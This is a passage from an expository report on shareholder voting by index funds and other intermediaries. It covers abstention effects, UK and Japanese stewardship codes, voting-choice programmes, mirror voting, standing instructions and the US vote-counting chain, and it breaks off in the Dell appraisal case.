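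The deeper disagreement is about what an index fund's investors want. If they want returns that match the index, the fund succeeds even when a company it holds declines, because the index falls by the same amount. Daly's description of the fund's task fits this view. But people save for retirement to have money later, and a better board would raise the value of both the index and their savings. Pension law fits this second view better, because it requires trustees to act for the purpose of providing benefits. A collective trust that stopped voting would therefore need the SEC's approval and would also have to satisfy ERISA, under which deciding whether to vote is a fiduciary decision.

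### Whether abstaining is neutral

The case for abstaining is that index investors bought the whole market and never asked anyone to express a view on a particular company's strategy. If their manager abstains, the decision is left to shareholders who chose the company and may have studied it. Lund makes a similar argument for taking the vote away from passive funds.

The effect on the result, however, depends on the company's voting rules. Suppose index funds own 20 million of a company's 100 million shares. Other shareholders vote 36 million shares for a proposal and 30 million against, and the owners of the remaining 14 million take no part.

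| Votes needed to pass | Index funds stay away | Index funds abstain | Index funds vote for |
|---|---|---|---|
| More for than against | Passes, 36 to 30 | Passes, 36 to 30 | Passes, 56 to 30 |
| Majority of shares present | Passes, 36 of 66 | Fails, 36 of 86 | Passes, 56 of 86 |
| Majority of all shares | Fails, 36 of 100 | Fails, 36 of 100 | Passes, 56 of 100 |

Abstaining is neutral only in the top row. If a proposal needs a majority of the shares present, abstaining has the effect of a vote against. If a merger or charter amendment needs a majority of all shares, so does not voting at all. NVIDIA's 2025 charter amendment narrowly failed, and it would have fallen much further short if the index funds that supported it had not voted.

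Funds that stay away entirely can also leave a meeting without a quorum, which is why the SEC mentions voting "abstain" as an option. Hu, Bishop and Partnoy estimate that about 3% of meetings would lack a quorum without index funds.

Even where abstaining has no direct effect on the count, it gives the other voters more power. If BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street all gave up their 29% of the votes at the median S&P 500 company, every other voter's share would rise by about 40%. A founder's share of the votes cast would rise from 20% to 28%, and 36% of the old total would be enough to win.

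Who would gain from abstention varies by company. Index funds tend to side with management on contested questions, so challengers might do better without their votes at a company with widely spread ownership. Where founders or executives own a large block, abstention would make them harder to remove. It could also defeat a campaign like Engine No. 1's at Exxon. A manager that abstains everywhere therefore still affects who runs companies, without examining its effect at each one.

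### Duties in Britain and the European Union

European law does not require fund managers to vote on everything either, but it makes it easier to see when they don't vote. Under the EU's 2017 revision of its Shareholder Rights Directive, asset managers and large institutional investors must publish a policy on how they engage with companies and report each year on how they have voted, including their most significant votes and their use of proxy advisors. Those that choose not to do so must publicly explain why. Separate EU rules require managers of retail funds to have a strategy for when and how they will vote, for the exclusive benefit of the fund.

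Britain kept similar rules after it left the EU. Trustees of most sizeable British workplace pension schemes must also state their voting policy and report on the votes cast on their behalf. A British or European index fund manager could still decide not to vote, but it would have to defend that choice publicly. An American manager would mainly need to get the fund board's agreement and tell investors. Britain also has a voluntary stewardship code, with standards that go beyond the legal requirements.

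## Stewardship codes and their record

A stewardship code is a set of principles on how investors should monitor companies and vote their shares. Signing one is usually voluntary. Britain published the first in 2010, and 19 jurisdictions have adopted codes, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Global Influence of Stewardship Codes on Shareholder Voting and Corporate Governance* (2025), in which Trang Nguyen and Charles Wang of Harvard Business School summarise their research.

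Stewardship codes work mainly through disclosure. Japan's code uses "comply or explain", which requires investors that sign it to follow each principle or explain publicly why they do not. Britain's code has used "apply and explain" since 2020, which requires signatories to follow the principles that fit their business and describe how they did so.

If a fund manager signs a code that includes a principle on voting and then ignores most of its ballots, it can still satisfy a comply-or-explain code by giving a sufficient reason, such as the cost. An apply-and-explain code requires the manager to show how it used its rights, and whoever runs the code can reject its report. Breaking either kind of code is not in itself illegal. The manager might be removed from the list of signatories, whereas a manager that neglects a fiduciary duty may have to answer to a regulator or a court. The EU's Shareholder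 Rights Directive falls between a code and a fiduciary duty, because it is binding law but works by comply or explain.

Being a signatory to a stewardship code has some commercial value. When Britain last revised its code, several investors asked for time to adjust because their status as signatories was commercially sensitive, according to the *Feedback statement* (2025) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator that runs the code. If clients prefer managers who have signed, a code gives managers a reason to take stewardship seriously even though they keep little of the gain from it. But managers earn signatory status by writing a good report, which they can do without monitoring companies well.

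### Britain's three attempts

By 2010, institutions owned most of the shares in British listed companies but had little incentive to supervise the managers. According to ECGI, a European network of corporate governance researchers, critics thought this passivity had let managers take excessive risks before the financial crisis. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) wrote the UK Stewardship Code after Sir David Walker recommended such a code in a 2009 report on bank governance.

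Under the code's seven principles, investors were to publish a stewardship policy, manage conflicts of interest, monitor companies, decide when to step up pressure, act with other investors where appropriate, have a clear voting policy and report on what they did. The FRC made only minor changes in 2012. The code was voluntary, but a separate rule from the financial regulator required asset managers to disclose whether they complied with it and, if not, what they did instead.

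In 2016 the FRC began sorting signatories to its stewardship code into three tiers. Only 40 reached the top tier at first, but about two years later 200 of the 278 signatories were in it, largely because they had expanded their policy statements. Sir John Kingman, who reviewed the FRC for the government, found in *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018) that the tiers mostly reflected what investors wrote, not what their stewardship achieved. He recommended that the code focus on outcomes, and that the government seriously consider abolishing it if it remained "simply a driver of boilerplate reporting".

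The FRC published a replacement in October 2019. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons called the draft "the FRC's last throw of the dice for the Code". The new code required investors to report on their activities and the results before the FRC would list them as signatories. It also covered environmental, social and governance factors for the first time.

The new requirements produced very long reports. In *2026 FRC Stewardship Code*, ShareSoc, which represents individual shareholders, complains that fund managers spent vast amounts of time and money proving they were good stewards, and that this risked becoming a box-ticking exercise.

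The third version, the FRC's *The UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025), took effect in January 2026. Investors describe their policies once every four years and report annually on their actions and the results, including setbacks. They must also disclose how much of their money follows an index and the resources and technology they use for stewardship, which would presumably include an AI system that assesses ballots.

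Signatories can hire a proxy advisor but remain accountable for their stewardship. A manager that automatically follows its advisor's voting recommendations could still sign, but it would have to explain how it supervises the advisor. The code has a separate principle for proxy advisors that sign. Some respondents wanted stricter requirements for them, but the FRC replied that it does not regulate proxy advisors.

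Few investors have left the UK Stewardship Code during the move to its 2026 version. The final list under the old code had 291 signatories with £57.3 trillion in assets, according to the FRC's *Latest signatories announced ahead of transition to UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2026). In July 2026 there were 290 signatories, 191 of which had qualified under the new code, according to the FRC's *Latest UK Stewardship Code signatories confirmed during transition to the 2026 Code* (2026).

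In its first review of the new reports, the FRC (2026) found that about 70% were shorter than the year before and that the average length had fallen by 20%. It praised the case studies of conversations with companies, and wanted more on how investors oversee the outside managers they hire. Shorter reports and good case studies help readers, but they don't answer Kingman's question about results. Managers choose their own case studies, so even excellent ones reveal little about how a manager treats the typical company it owns. The FRC also promised not to remove any existing signatory after its 2026 application, so the first year could not show whether the FRC would reject investors who reported poorly.

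### What stewardship is for

The most disputed change in the new British code was to the definition of stewardship. Under the 2020 definition, creating long-term value for savers should also bring "sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society". The FRC said some people had read this as requiring every signatory to deliver those wider benefits as separate objectives. In its draft replacement, the FRC said only that good stewardship "may lead to" them.

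Signatories objected to losing the explicit reference to the environment and society, according to IPE's *FRC defends changes to UK Stewardship Code definition*. Minerva Analytics, a voting research firm, also criticised the new definition. The FRC then compromised by borrowing language from the law on company directors' duties. The final text defines stewardship as creating "long-term sustainable value for clients and beneficiaries". Supporting text adds that investors should have regard to the economy, the environment and society, on which beneficiaries' interests depend. Some financial experts still considered this a step down from the 2020 version, according to Portfolio Adviser's *FRC updates Stewardship Code and adopts amended definition*. ShareSoc welcomed the change because it had found the old definition confusing.

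The change in definition probably matters less than has been argued. Suppose a factory's pollution adds £20 million to its own profits and costs other listed companies £100 million. An index fund that owns all of them loses money overall, so it has a reason to object under either definition. The 2026 code also keeps a principle on risks that investors can't avoid by diversifying. The change matters more when the harm falls on people whose losses don't affect the fund's investors, because the 2026 wording gives a manager much less basis for acting on their behalf than the 2020 wording did.

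### Why Japan wanted more active investors

Japanese boards traditionally consisted mostly of executives promoted from within. Banks, insurers and business partners owned many of the shares, and companies often owned stakes in one another, known as cross-shareholdings. These owners were reluctant to upset a customer or borrower by voting against its president. Yoshikawa explains in an article from Waseda University that many people also saw domestic institutional investors as passive and foreign ones as more active.

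According to Nguyen and Wang, Britain's stewardship code was meant to curb short-term thinking and make investors more responsive to public concerns, while Japan's emphasised shareholder rights. The Japanese aim is easier to reconcile with what investors owe their clients. A pension fund's members gain when the fund presses a complacent board to use the company's money better, but they may lose some of their returns when it presses a bank to take fewer risks for the public's sake.

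The main steps were:

| Year | Reform |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The Financial Services Agency, Japan's financial regulator, introduces the stewardship code |
| 2015 | Japan introduces a separate corporate governance code for companies |
| 2017 | The first revision of the stewardship code encourages investors to disclose their voting records |
| 2020 | The second revision adds a principle for proxy advisors and other service providers, and asks investors to consider sustainability |
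| 2025 | The third revision promotes joint talks with companies and asks investors to reveal their holdings to companies that ask |

Signing Japan's stewardship code is easier than signing Britain's. An investor publishes its acceptance and how it follows the code, then notifies the Financial Services Agency, which adds its name to a list, according to the agency's *Finalisation of Japan's Stewardship Code (Third revision)* (2025). By 2017 the list had 214 names, 99 of them foreign (Board Agenda, 2017).

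Disclosing votes could put more pressure on investors than publishing a policy statement does. Once an insurer publishes its votes, its clients can see whether it keeps supporting weak managers at companies that buy its insurance.

The latest revision of Japan's code addresses companies' difficulty in seeing who decides how their shares are voted, since many investors hold shares through custodian banks. Finding out requires an expensive survey that takes at least two months, according to Sustainable Investor's *Japan Stewardship Code Changes Invite Better Engagement*. The Financial Services Agency's *Revision of the Stewardship Code* (2025) also shortened the code, because the agency worried that more detailed requirements would encourage investors to comply in form only. Kingman made a similar complaint about Britain.

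Opposition to Japanese managers has grown. The Japan Times (2024) reported that 13.1% of resolutions at the large Japanese companies in the Nikkei 225 index drew at least 10% of votes against in the year to June 2024. Management can still win easily with 10% against it, so the growth in dissent does not mean that management lost more votes.

The stewardship code is only one possible cause of opposition to directors. Computershare's *Japan 2024 AGM Season Review* (2024) attributes this opposition partly to investors' concern about cross-shareholdings. It also reports that ISS recommended votes against management 66% more often than in 2023, and Glass Lewis 17% more often, as both tightened their policies for Japan.

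Tsukioka (2020), in *The impact of Japan's stewardship code on shareholder voting*, provides better evidence by examining which investors changed how they voted. Trust banks, which combine commercial banking with managing assets for others, and insurers became more likely to vote against a company's top executives if they had accepted the code and did not lend to the company. In an earlier version of the paper, Tsukioka found this change when the company was less profitable than others in its industry, as one would expect if investors had started to judge performance.

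A general change in attitudes to Japanese managers should have affected lenders too. The result therefore suggests that the code, or something that happened alongside it, influenced investors who were free to act more than those with a business relationship to protect. American research on fund managers and company retirement plans points to a similar problem.

### Codes where one owner controls the company

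Other countries copied the British code closely. Puchniak and Lim (2020), in *The False Hope of Stewardship in the Context of Controlling Shareholders*, found that about 81% of codes outside Britain included all seven of its original principles. But share ownership in most of those countries is very different. In Britain, institutions together own a majority of the typical listed company, so they can replace the board if they agree. In much of the world, a family, the state or a parent company has control.

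In *The False Hope of Stewardship in the Context of Controlling Shareholders*, Puchniak (2023) calls British-style stewardship a "legal misfit" in places where companies have controlling shareholders. Suppose a family owns 55% of a company and institutions own 30%. Even if a code persuaded every institution to vote against a director, the family could keep her on the board. Private talks would also be less effective, because the institutions could not threaten to win a vote. In a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Puchniak explains that his case draws on 22 country studies and data on every stewardship code.

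The argument is strongest when the controlling owner has more than half the votes. An owner with 30% can lose if most other shareholders turn out and vote together. Institutions can also matter where the law gives minority shareholders a separate vote, for example on a deal between the company and its controlling owner. In Japan, insiders often relied on friendly shareholders rather than a single majority owner, so a code that changed how some of those shareholders voted could weaken the insiders.

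Founding families control many of South Korea's largest companies. A governance reform bill that won overwhelming support in the National Assembly aims to strengthen protections for minority shareholders, according to Minerva Analytics (2025). Unlike a stewardship code, company law can restrain a controlling family even if fund managers do not monitor the company.

A government may have other reasons to adopt a stewardship code that can't do what the British one was designed to do. *Faux Convergence in Asian Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that Asian jurisdictions often adopt the form of British and American rules and adapt their function to local needs. Puchniak suggests that a code may also serve as a "halo signal", adopted to show foreign investors the government's commitment to international standards.

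### Whether codes change votes

Nguyen and Wang studied shareholder votes in nine jurisdictions that adopted codes between 2014 and 2017. They found no significant change in overall voting patterns, but at companies with few American institutional investors, shareholders became more likely to oppose management on contested items.

The change came mainly from American investors, not local ones. After a jurisdiction adopted a code, American institutions invested in more of its companies, and they were more willing to oppose management. This fits the idea of a halo signal. It also means that a code might increase votes against management by attracting different shareholders, without changing how existing shareholders vote.

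This seems to conflict with Tsukioka's finding that some Japanese institutions changed their behaviour. Both could be right, because an average across nine jurisdictions may not show a change in one of them, and Tsukioka found the effect only among certain investors. Neither study rules out other causes. Japan introduced its corporate governance code a year after its stewardship code, and the governance code alone might have attracted foreign investors. The Government Pension Investment Fund, the country's largest asset owner, was promoting stewardship at the same time, so managers who wanted its business had a reason to vote more carefully even without a code.

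The effect of Britain's second stewardship code is similarly hard to isolate. Britain was due to put the EU directive's reporting rules into law by June 2019, four months before the FRC published the code. If British investors became more active in 2020, either the rules or the code could be the cause.

A better test would compare how signatories and non-signatories voted on the same items at the same companies, and whether the gap between them changed after the code. A reform that changed the company would then affect both groups' votes. But investors choose whether to sign, and those already planning to be tougher may be the most willing. A rule that forced investors above a certain size to sign would help, because researchers could compare investors just above and just below the cutoff, as Malenko and Shen did with companies around ISS's cutoff. Researchers would also need each investor's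 votes from before the code, but Japan only began encouraging investors to publish theirs in 2017.

Even a clear change in votes can be hard to interpret. According to Glass Lewis' *United Kingdom Proxy Season Review 2026* (2026), 20 pay reports at companies in the FTSE 350, an index of larger British companies, drew opposition of 20% or more in 2025. In 2026, the first season under Britain's new code, ten did, and shareholders defeated none of them. As in the United States, companies may have given way before the vote, or investors may have become more tolerant, since most pay policies put to a vote that year proposed an increase.

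## Returning votes to savers, mirroring other holders and standing instructions

Under stewardship codes, fund managers keep the vote but are expected to use it better. Other reforms would let savers choose a voting policy for the shares behind their money, have index funds copy the votes of other shareholders, or let people who own shares directly sign an instruction covering all future meetings. The SEC accepts the first two as alternatives to the manager deciding. Any of these reforms might shorten the chain from saver to company, but each might also replace someone's judgment with another automatic step.

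### How voting choice works

BlackRock opened pass-through voting to institutional clients in some of its pooled funds in 2022. Vanguard and State Street began offering it to individuals in 2023. The table draws on the comparison in *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026).

| | BlackRock | State Street | Vanguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may choose | Institutions in certain funds; some individuals, in a pilot | Institutions and individuals in eligible funds | Individuals, financial advisers and retirement plans in eligible funds |
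| Menu | 16 outside policies for institutions, 7 for individuals | 11 policies besides its own | 5 policies, including its own |
| If an investor does nothing | The manager's stewardship team votes | The manager's stewardship team votes | The manager's stewardship team votes |

Individual savers choose a voting policy rather than voting on each proposal. A Vanguard investor can choose Vanguard's own policy, the recommendations of each company's board, a Glass Lewis policy focused on environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks, mirror voting, or a "wealth-focused" policy from Egan-Jones. The Egan-Jones policy is to vote against environmental and social proposals unless they directly add to the company's value. She can't oppose a particular NVIDIA director, for instance, because her choice covers every company in the fund. Vanguard also applies it automatically to other funds she owns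 as they join the programme.

The fund splits its votes to reflect these choices, with each investor's policy directing a proportionate share, as Vanguard's *Investor Choice* explains. Suppose a fund owns a million shares in a company. Investors with 3% of the fund's assets have chosen to follow company boards, investors with 1% have chosen the ESG policy, and the rest have not chosen a policy. If the ESG policy supports a shareholder proposal that both the board and Vanguard's stewardship team oppose, the fund casts 10,000 votes for it and 990,000 against.

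In a company retirement plan, the employer can choose one voting policy for the whole plan or let its workers choose. Brav and colleagues suggest that employers' choices may partly explain why the board-aligned policy is popular. A worker's savings could be used to support company boards because the managers of her own company liked that policy.

Voting choice reduces the number of intermediaries for a large pension fund that writes its own policy and has staff to apply it. An individual mostly just replaces the stewardship team's rules with a proxy advisor's. The policy's name may also tell her little about how her shares will be voted. In the year to June 2025, votes under the Glass Lewis ESG policy differed from Vanguard's on 44% of votes to approve a company's auditor, largely because the policy is to vote against auditors who have served for 20 years or more. Brav and colleagues also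 looked at 1,014 director votes on which the ESG policy differed from Glass Lewis's benchmark. They couldn't match 350 of them to any reason in the published guidelines.

### How many savers choose

By July 2026, 507,000 investors with $151.3 billion had chosen a voting policy at Vanguard, up from just over 80,000 investors in the 2025 season. ThinkAdvisor's *Vanguard Adds $1.4T S&P Funds to Investor Proxy Program* (2025) put the number of eligible investors at roughly 20 million for 2026, so about 2.5% took part. They held perhaps 6% of the eligible money, since the programme already covered more than $1 trillion before Vanguard added $1.4 trillion in S&P funds. The average participant had about $300,000, which suggests that many are wealthy or that advisers and retirement plans are choosing for other people.

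These numbers are far below the 66% of investors who said, in a survey Vanguard published in 2025, that they would take part if their retirement plan offered voting choice. Small obstacles seem to matter a lot. In the early pilot, nearly 5% of invited investors with accounts at Vanguard itself made a choice, compared with 1.7% of those who held its funds through another broker and had to use a separate website.

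Institutions take part much more than individuals do. BlackRock's clients use voting choice for $812 billion of the $3.65 trillion that is eligible, or 22%, and most of that money belongs to institutions. A pension fund has more at stake in each vote than an individual does, and often employs someone to consider it.

In the July figures, 38% chose the board-aligned policy. In the eight funds Brav and colleagues studied in 2025, that policy had 24% of participating assets. The comparison is rough because the programme has grown much larger since then. Another 35% of participating assets in 2025 were in Vanguard's own policy, which would have applied even if investors had made no choice.

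### Who gains when a large block splits

At such low participation, voting choice changes almost no results. Brav and colleagues therefore asked what would have happened if every investor in Vanguard's index funds had picked a policy, in the same proportions as people in the pilot. Of the 132 votes in the 2025 season that ended with between 40% and 60% support, 14 would have had the opposite result.

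Most of those changes would have hurt management. Six shareholder proposals would have passed instead of failing, and six management proposals, five of them on executive pay, would have failed. At eBay, for example, a proposal to make it easier for shareholders to call a special meeting would have won 55.2% instead of the 49.0% it got with Vanguard voting against it. The other two would have helped management by electing directors who had narrowly lost.

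In 2024, Tesla shareholders narrowly passed proposals to adopt simple majority voting and to elect every director annually, with Vanguard's support and against management's wishes. Both would have failed by less than half a percentage point if Vanguard's votes had matched the choices of participating investors, because 36% of participating assets had followed company boards or gone unvoted.

Splitting up a large block therefore weakens whichever side its manager supports. Vanguard usually supports management, so challengers would probably gain more often than they lost, but they would lose some of their most valuable support when they did persuade Vanguard. The net effect depends on which investors take part. If 38% of all Vanguard investors chose the board-aligned policy, challengers would gain less than the 2025 figures suggest. The millions who have not chosen a policy may have different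 views from the few who have.

### When choice makes investors worse off

According to ECGI's *2026 Global Corporate Governance Colloquium* (2026), Lund, one of the researchers on the Vanguard study, warned of another drawback to spreading votes among many small holders, who have less reason to pay attention than large holders do.

Malenko and Malenko (2023), in *Voting Choice*, model this trade-off. A fund votes on a proposal that has two kinds of value. One is the same for every investor, such as the effect on profits. It is uncertain, but the fund manager has some information about it. The other is personal, such as how strongly an investor feels about the environment. Each investor can leave her vote with the manager or cast it herself.

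If all investors want the same thing, letting each one choose whether to vote or leave it to the fund manager works best. Those who know less than the manager leave their votes with the manager, and those who know more, such as a pension fund with local knowledge, vote for themselves. Requiring every investor to vote would be worse because it would add uninformed votes.

The result can change when investors want different things. Suppose a fund has 100 investors with equal stakes, and a proposal is equally likely to add $10 to each investor's savings or take $10 away. The manager can tell which with 80% accuracy. When the manager thinks the proposal will lose money, passing it costs each investor $6 on average. One investor cares about the cause and values seeing the proposal pass at $12, so she keeps her vote and supports it. If hers is the deciding vote, she gains $6 on balance, while the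 other 99 investors lose a total of $594.

An investor who keeps her vote has no reason to count the losses this causes other investors. As a group, investors can therefore be better off if the manager votes for everyone, even when they disagree about values. Stronger disagreement doesn't necessarily improve the case for letting investors choose whether to delegate. If moderate investors develop strong views too, most of them will keep their votes and the manager's information will go to waste. If only the investors at the extremes become more extreme, the moderates still delegate, and choice can be better than leaving every vote to the manager. But with enough very extreme investors, too many votes may stay with the manager, and even requiring everyone to vote can be better than choice.

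Voting choice can also reduce research into shareholder proposals. A manager with fewer votes has less reason to study a proposal, which gives more investors a reason to take their votes back. In the worst case, nobody studies the proposal. Smaller funds might make up for this by doing more research, since their votes are more likely to decide the result once a large block has split.

These losses are probably small at Vanguard today, where nearly everyone still delegates. The model also assumes that the manager has knowledge worth preserving, yet the large managers spend only a few days a year on the average company. Still, it explains why a manager might offer choice even when choice hurts investors as a group, since some clients would otherwise take their money elsewhere.

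### How mirror voting works

Mirror voting is meant to cancel out index funds' influence while still counting their shares toward a quorum. If other shareholders vote 60% for a proposal and 40% against, the fund splits its votes the same way.

Atkinson and Macey, in *Mirroring the Market*, support the idea but use a company with 100 shares to show a flaw in the usual version. An index fund owns 50 shares and active investors own the other 50. Active investors vote only one of their shares, in favour of a proposal. The fund mirrors that 100% support by casting all 50 of its votes in favour. The 51 votes meet the quorum and are a majority of all shares, so the proposal passes even though active investors did not vote 49 of their 50 shares.

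Turnout is never that low at a large company, but mirroring can also change a result at more ordinary turnout. Suppose a merger needs a majority of a company's 100 shares, and the fund holds 50 of them. Active investors hold the other 50, and they vote 20 for and 10 against and leave 20 unvoted. On their own they would have rejected the merger, since 20 is less than half of 50. But the fund splits its shares two to one and adds about 33 votes in favour, so the merger passes with about 53 votes.

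Atkinson and Macey would also have funds mirror shareholders who don't vote, where the voting rule makes not voting affect the result. In the merger example, the fund would cast 20 votes for and 10 against and leave the other 20 uncast, and the merger would fail with 40 of 100 votes in favor. Funds would need software that tracks the voting rule for each item, and they would sometimes have to deliberately leave votes uncast, which conflicts with the common belief that managers must always vote.

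The Texas Stock Exchange wants to apply mirroring to a different group of shares, those whose owners have given their brokers no instructions, according to *Texas Stock Exchange Proposes Mandatory “Mirror Voting” for Uninstructed Shares* (2026). Lipton (2026), in *So the new Texas Stock Exchange*, thinks this would stop those shares from counting as votes against mergers and charter amendments. NVIDIA's 2025 charter amendment would have passed under such a rule. The 3.2 billion uninstructed shares would have split about 99 to 1 in favour, like the votes cast, raising support from 65% to about 78% of all shares, above the required two thirds. The same rule could also help a merger pass when few shareholders had considered it.

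### Whether mirroring would change results

Hu and colleagues recounted almost 645,000 ballot items from 2005 to 2025 to see how many results would have changed if index funds had followed different rules. The last two rows cover fewer items because the advisors' recommendations were not always available.

| Rule for index funds | Results changed | Changes that went against management |
|---|---|---|
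| Copy other shareholders in proportion | 12 | 17% |
| Vote as management recommends | 1,439 | 0% |
| Abstain | 1,996 | 91% |
| Vote as Glass Lewis recommends | 2,346 | 89% |
| Vote as ISS recommends | 2,890 | 96% |

Hu and colleagues' count of twelve changes in two decades is weak evidence that mirror voting is almost harmless, because their method practically guarantees a tiny number. Instead of using the index funds' actual votes, they assumed that the funds had voted in the same proportions as everyone else at each meeting. If the funds had, telling them to copy everyone else would change nothing.

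Suppose index funds cast 30 of 100 votes and a proposal wins by 55 to 45. Under the assumption, 55% of the other shareholders also supported it, so mirroring gives the same result. But if the index funds voted 27 to 3 in favour, the other shareholders opposed the proposal by 42 to 28, and mirroring would have defeated it. Hu and colleagues give an example with these proportions, but their method can't find such cases in the data. The 12 changes came from the way they handled abstentions. When they made the index funds vote for or against every item, no results changed.

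The assumption is least realistic on the votes that matter most, because Heath and colleagues found that index funds side with management more often than active funds do on contested items. The assumption also undermines one of the paper's most reassuring findings, that mirroring would not have changed the result for any of 7,757 director candidacies in contested elections.

In a revised abstract, Hu and colleagues say more cautiously that mirroring would have changed less than half a percent of results, and potentially much less, depending on the method. Half a percent of 645,000 results is about 3,200, or 160 a year. Most ballot items are never in doubt, so even a very small percentage could include many of the disputes that shareholders care about.

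Mirroring has a clearer advantage over staying away, because the funds' shares still count as present. Hu and colleagues estimate that without index funds, about 10% of items would come up at meetings that lacked a quorum under the company's own bylaws. The figure falls to just under 4% if every company used a one-third quorum, the lowest Delaware law allows, so an estimate of 3% or 4% is close to the minimum.

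### How other voters might respond

Recounting old votes also assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way. Lund and Talley (2026), in *House of Mirrors*, argue that they wouldn't. They use game theory to show that mirror voting can distort the group's decision and voters' incentives to gather information.

If BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street mirrored the rest of the market, every other vote at a typical S&P 500 company would count for about 40% more, just as if the three managers had not voted. An activist could gain the same influence with fewer shares, and management would have more reason to court friendly shareholders. Some active funds might do more research because their votes would count for more. Hu and colleagues accept that their estimates leave out these changes in behaviour, and think activists would probably spend less effort on the large managers and more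 on active funds.

Lund and Talley also complain that people use "mirror voting" to mean very different things. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was considering a rule to make large index fund managers copy the votes of their own clients who choose to vote, not those of the company's other shareholders. At Vanguard's current participation rate, about half a million people would decide the votes for 20 million. The INDEX Act, a bill in Congress, would let fund investors give voting instructions. For those who don't, as Hu and colleagues describe it, the fund would mirror the wider market's votes.

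If an index fund mirrors other shareholders' votes, its stewardship team's judgment and conflicts of interest no longer affect how it votes, but savers get no more say than before. The quality of the fund's vote depends entirely on those other shareholders. Some of them robovote, meaning they automatically vote as a proxy advisor recommends, so a fund that copied them would indirectly follow the advisor too.

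### Standing instructions to support the board

Individuals who own shares directly can vote them without going through a fund manager, but they leave most of their shares unvoted. In 2017 the law professor Jill Fisch proposed letting them give a standing instruction, a choice made once that applies to every later ballot. As Hu and colleagues describe the proposal, a shareholder could follow ISS, Glass Lewis or management, copy other shareholders, or abstain.

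ExxonMobil's programme, which SEC staff cleared in September 2025, offers only one of these options. Retail shareholders can sign up to have their shares voted as the board recommends. They can still vote differently at a particular meeting or cancel the instruction. Goldman Sachs planned a programme for its own retail shareholders in 2026.

Many people who sign up for a standing instruction would probably have supported the board anyway. Shareholders who side with management on every item own 76% of the retail shares that are voted. A standing instruction saves these shareholders time, and it can help a company reach a quorum or pass a popular charter amendment.

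However, it could protect a board that most voting shareholders want to replace. Suppose institutions own 60 of a company's 100 shares and vote 35 to 25 against a director. Individuals own the other 40 but vote only 13 of them, 11 for her and 2 against. She loses 37 to 36. If the owners of ten of the unvoted shares had signed a standing instruction, perhaps years earlier, she would have won 46 to 37. The activist group As You Sow and an association of religious investors objected that Exxon's programme could dilute institutional opposition in this way, and a police pension fund sued.

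Hu and colleagues estimate that if every retail shareholder at every company had given such an instruction, between 1,000 and 1,400 vote results would have changed over two decades. At a more realistic take-up of 5% to 10%, the estimate falls to 50 to 150. These are rough figures, scaled from the estimate for index funds that follow management.

In these programmes, shareholders give their voting instructions directly to the company. But the board decides what the only available instruction says, and shareholders who sign it give their votes to the people they are supposed to supervise. A company that offered Fisch's full menu would avoid much of this problem.

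### Investor assemblies

Hart, Landemore and Zingales propose that a fund choose some of its investors at random, as a court chooses jurors, and bring them together to hear from experts, discuss an issue and recommend how the fund should vote. A small group would then consider the issue carefully, instead of millions of savers giving it brief thought.

An assembly of 150 randomly chosen savers deals with the main reason savers ignore their votes. One of 20 million investors has almost no chance of affecting the result, but a member of the assembly might well change it, so it is worth her time to learn about the issue. The assembly could also represent savers better than today's voting programmes do. If all its members took part, their views would usually be within about eight percentage points of those of the fund's investors as a whole. The 507,000 people in Vanguard's programme opted in,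 so even a group that large may be unrepresentative.

An assembly would also have to decide for everyone, which could reduce the problem in Malenko and Malenko's model. Its members would have to listen to people who would bear the cost of their preferences, and they could hear what the manager knows before deciding. Whoever chose the experts and wrote the questions could still sway them. The fund would vote the shares of investors on the losing side against their wishes unless it also let them pick another policy.

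Vanguard faces about 170,000 votes a year, so an assembly could only set general principles, such as how much profit savers would give up for lower emissions. A stewardship team, a proxy advisor or an AI system (perhaps one trained on savers' own views) would still have to apply those principles to each ballot. An assembly therefore adds a step between savers and the votes, though it is one in which savers deliberate. An assembly would be much less useful for deciding whether a company has the wrong chief executive, because that depends more on facts about the company than on what savers value.

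## Lent shares, empty votes and uncertain counts

Whoever decides how to vote, the instruction counts only if it reaches the company's tally and matches a share that carries a vote. American investors can't be sure of either, because instructions pass through several firms, none of which sees the whole route, and funds regularly lend out shares and give up the votes that go with them.

### How an instruction reaches the count

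In the late 1960s, trading on Wall Street grew too large to handle with the paper certificates that recorded ownership. *In re Appraisal of Dell Inc* (Laster, 2016), an opinion from Delaware's business court, describes the system that replaced them. Banks and brokers deposit shares with the Depository Trust Company (DTC), and a DTC nominee called Cede & Co. appears on companies' registers as the owner. When investors trade, DTC adjusts electronic balances and the register stays the same. In August 2013, Cede was the registered owner of 87% of Dell's shares.

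DTC keeps most of these shares in one pool. A broker with 800 shares at DTC has a claim on 800 shares from the pool, but no particular share belongs to the broker or to any of its clients. The SEC's *Concept Release on the U.S. Proxy System* (2010) explains that the arrangement helps trades settle quickly but makes voting more complicated. State law gives the vote to the registered owner, so Cede has to pass it back toward the investors:

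1. The company sets a record date, and DTC lists how many shares each member bank and broker held that day.
2. DTC signs an "omnibus proxy", one document that gives those members the right to vote that many shares.
3. Most members have hired Broadridge to collect their clients' instructions, and have given it power of attorney to sign on their behalf.
4. Clients instruct Broadridge directly or through a voting platform such as ISS's.
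5. Broadridge sends the company's side a total for each bank or broker, and a tabulator counts the votes.

Parts of this chain depend on custom. No law requires DTC to sign the omnibus proxy, and in 2010 the SEC did not regulate tabulators. Broadridge said at the time that it had over 98% of the American market for processing these votes.

A fund often can't confirm that its vote was counted, also because of this chain. The fund knows how it voted, and Broadridge knows which account sent the vote but works for the bank. The tabulator sees only the bank's total, which might be 40 million votes for and 10 million against. The SEC found that nobody in the chain had all the information needed to confirm a single investor's vote, and that no rule required them to share what they had.

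### T. Rowe Price's vote for a deal it opposed

In 2013 Dell's founder and a private equity firm offered to buy the computer company. The fund manager T. Rowe Price, whose funds and clients held about 31 million shares, publicly opposed the deal because it thought the price was far too low. Its funds sought appraisal, a right under Delaware law that lets shareholders who did not vote for a merger ask a court to set a fair price.

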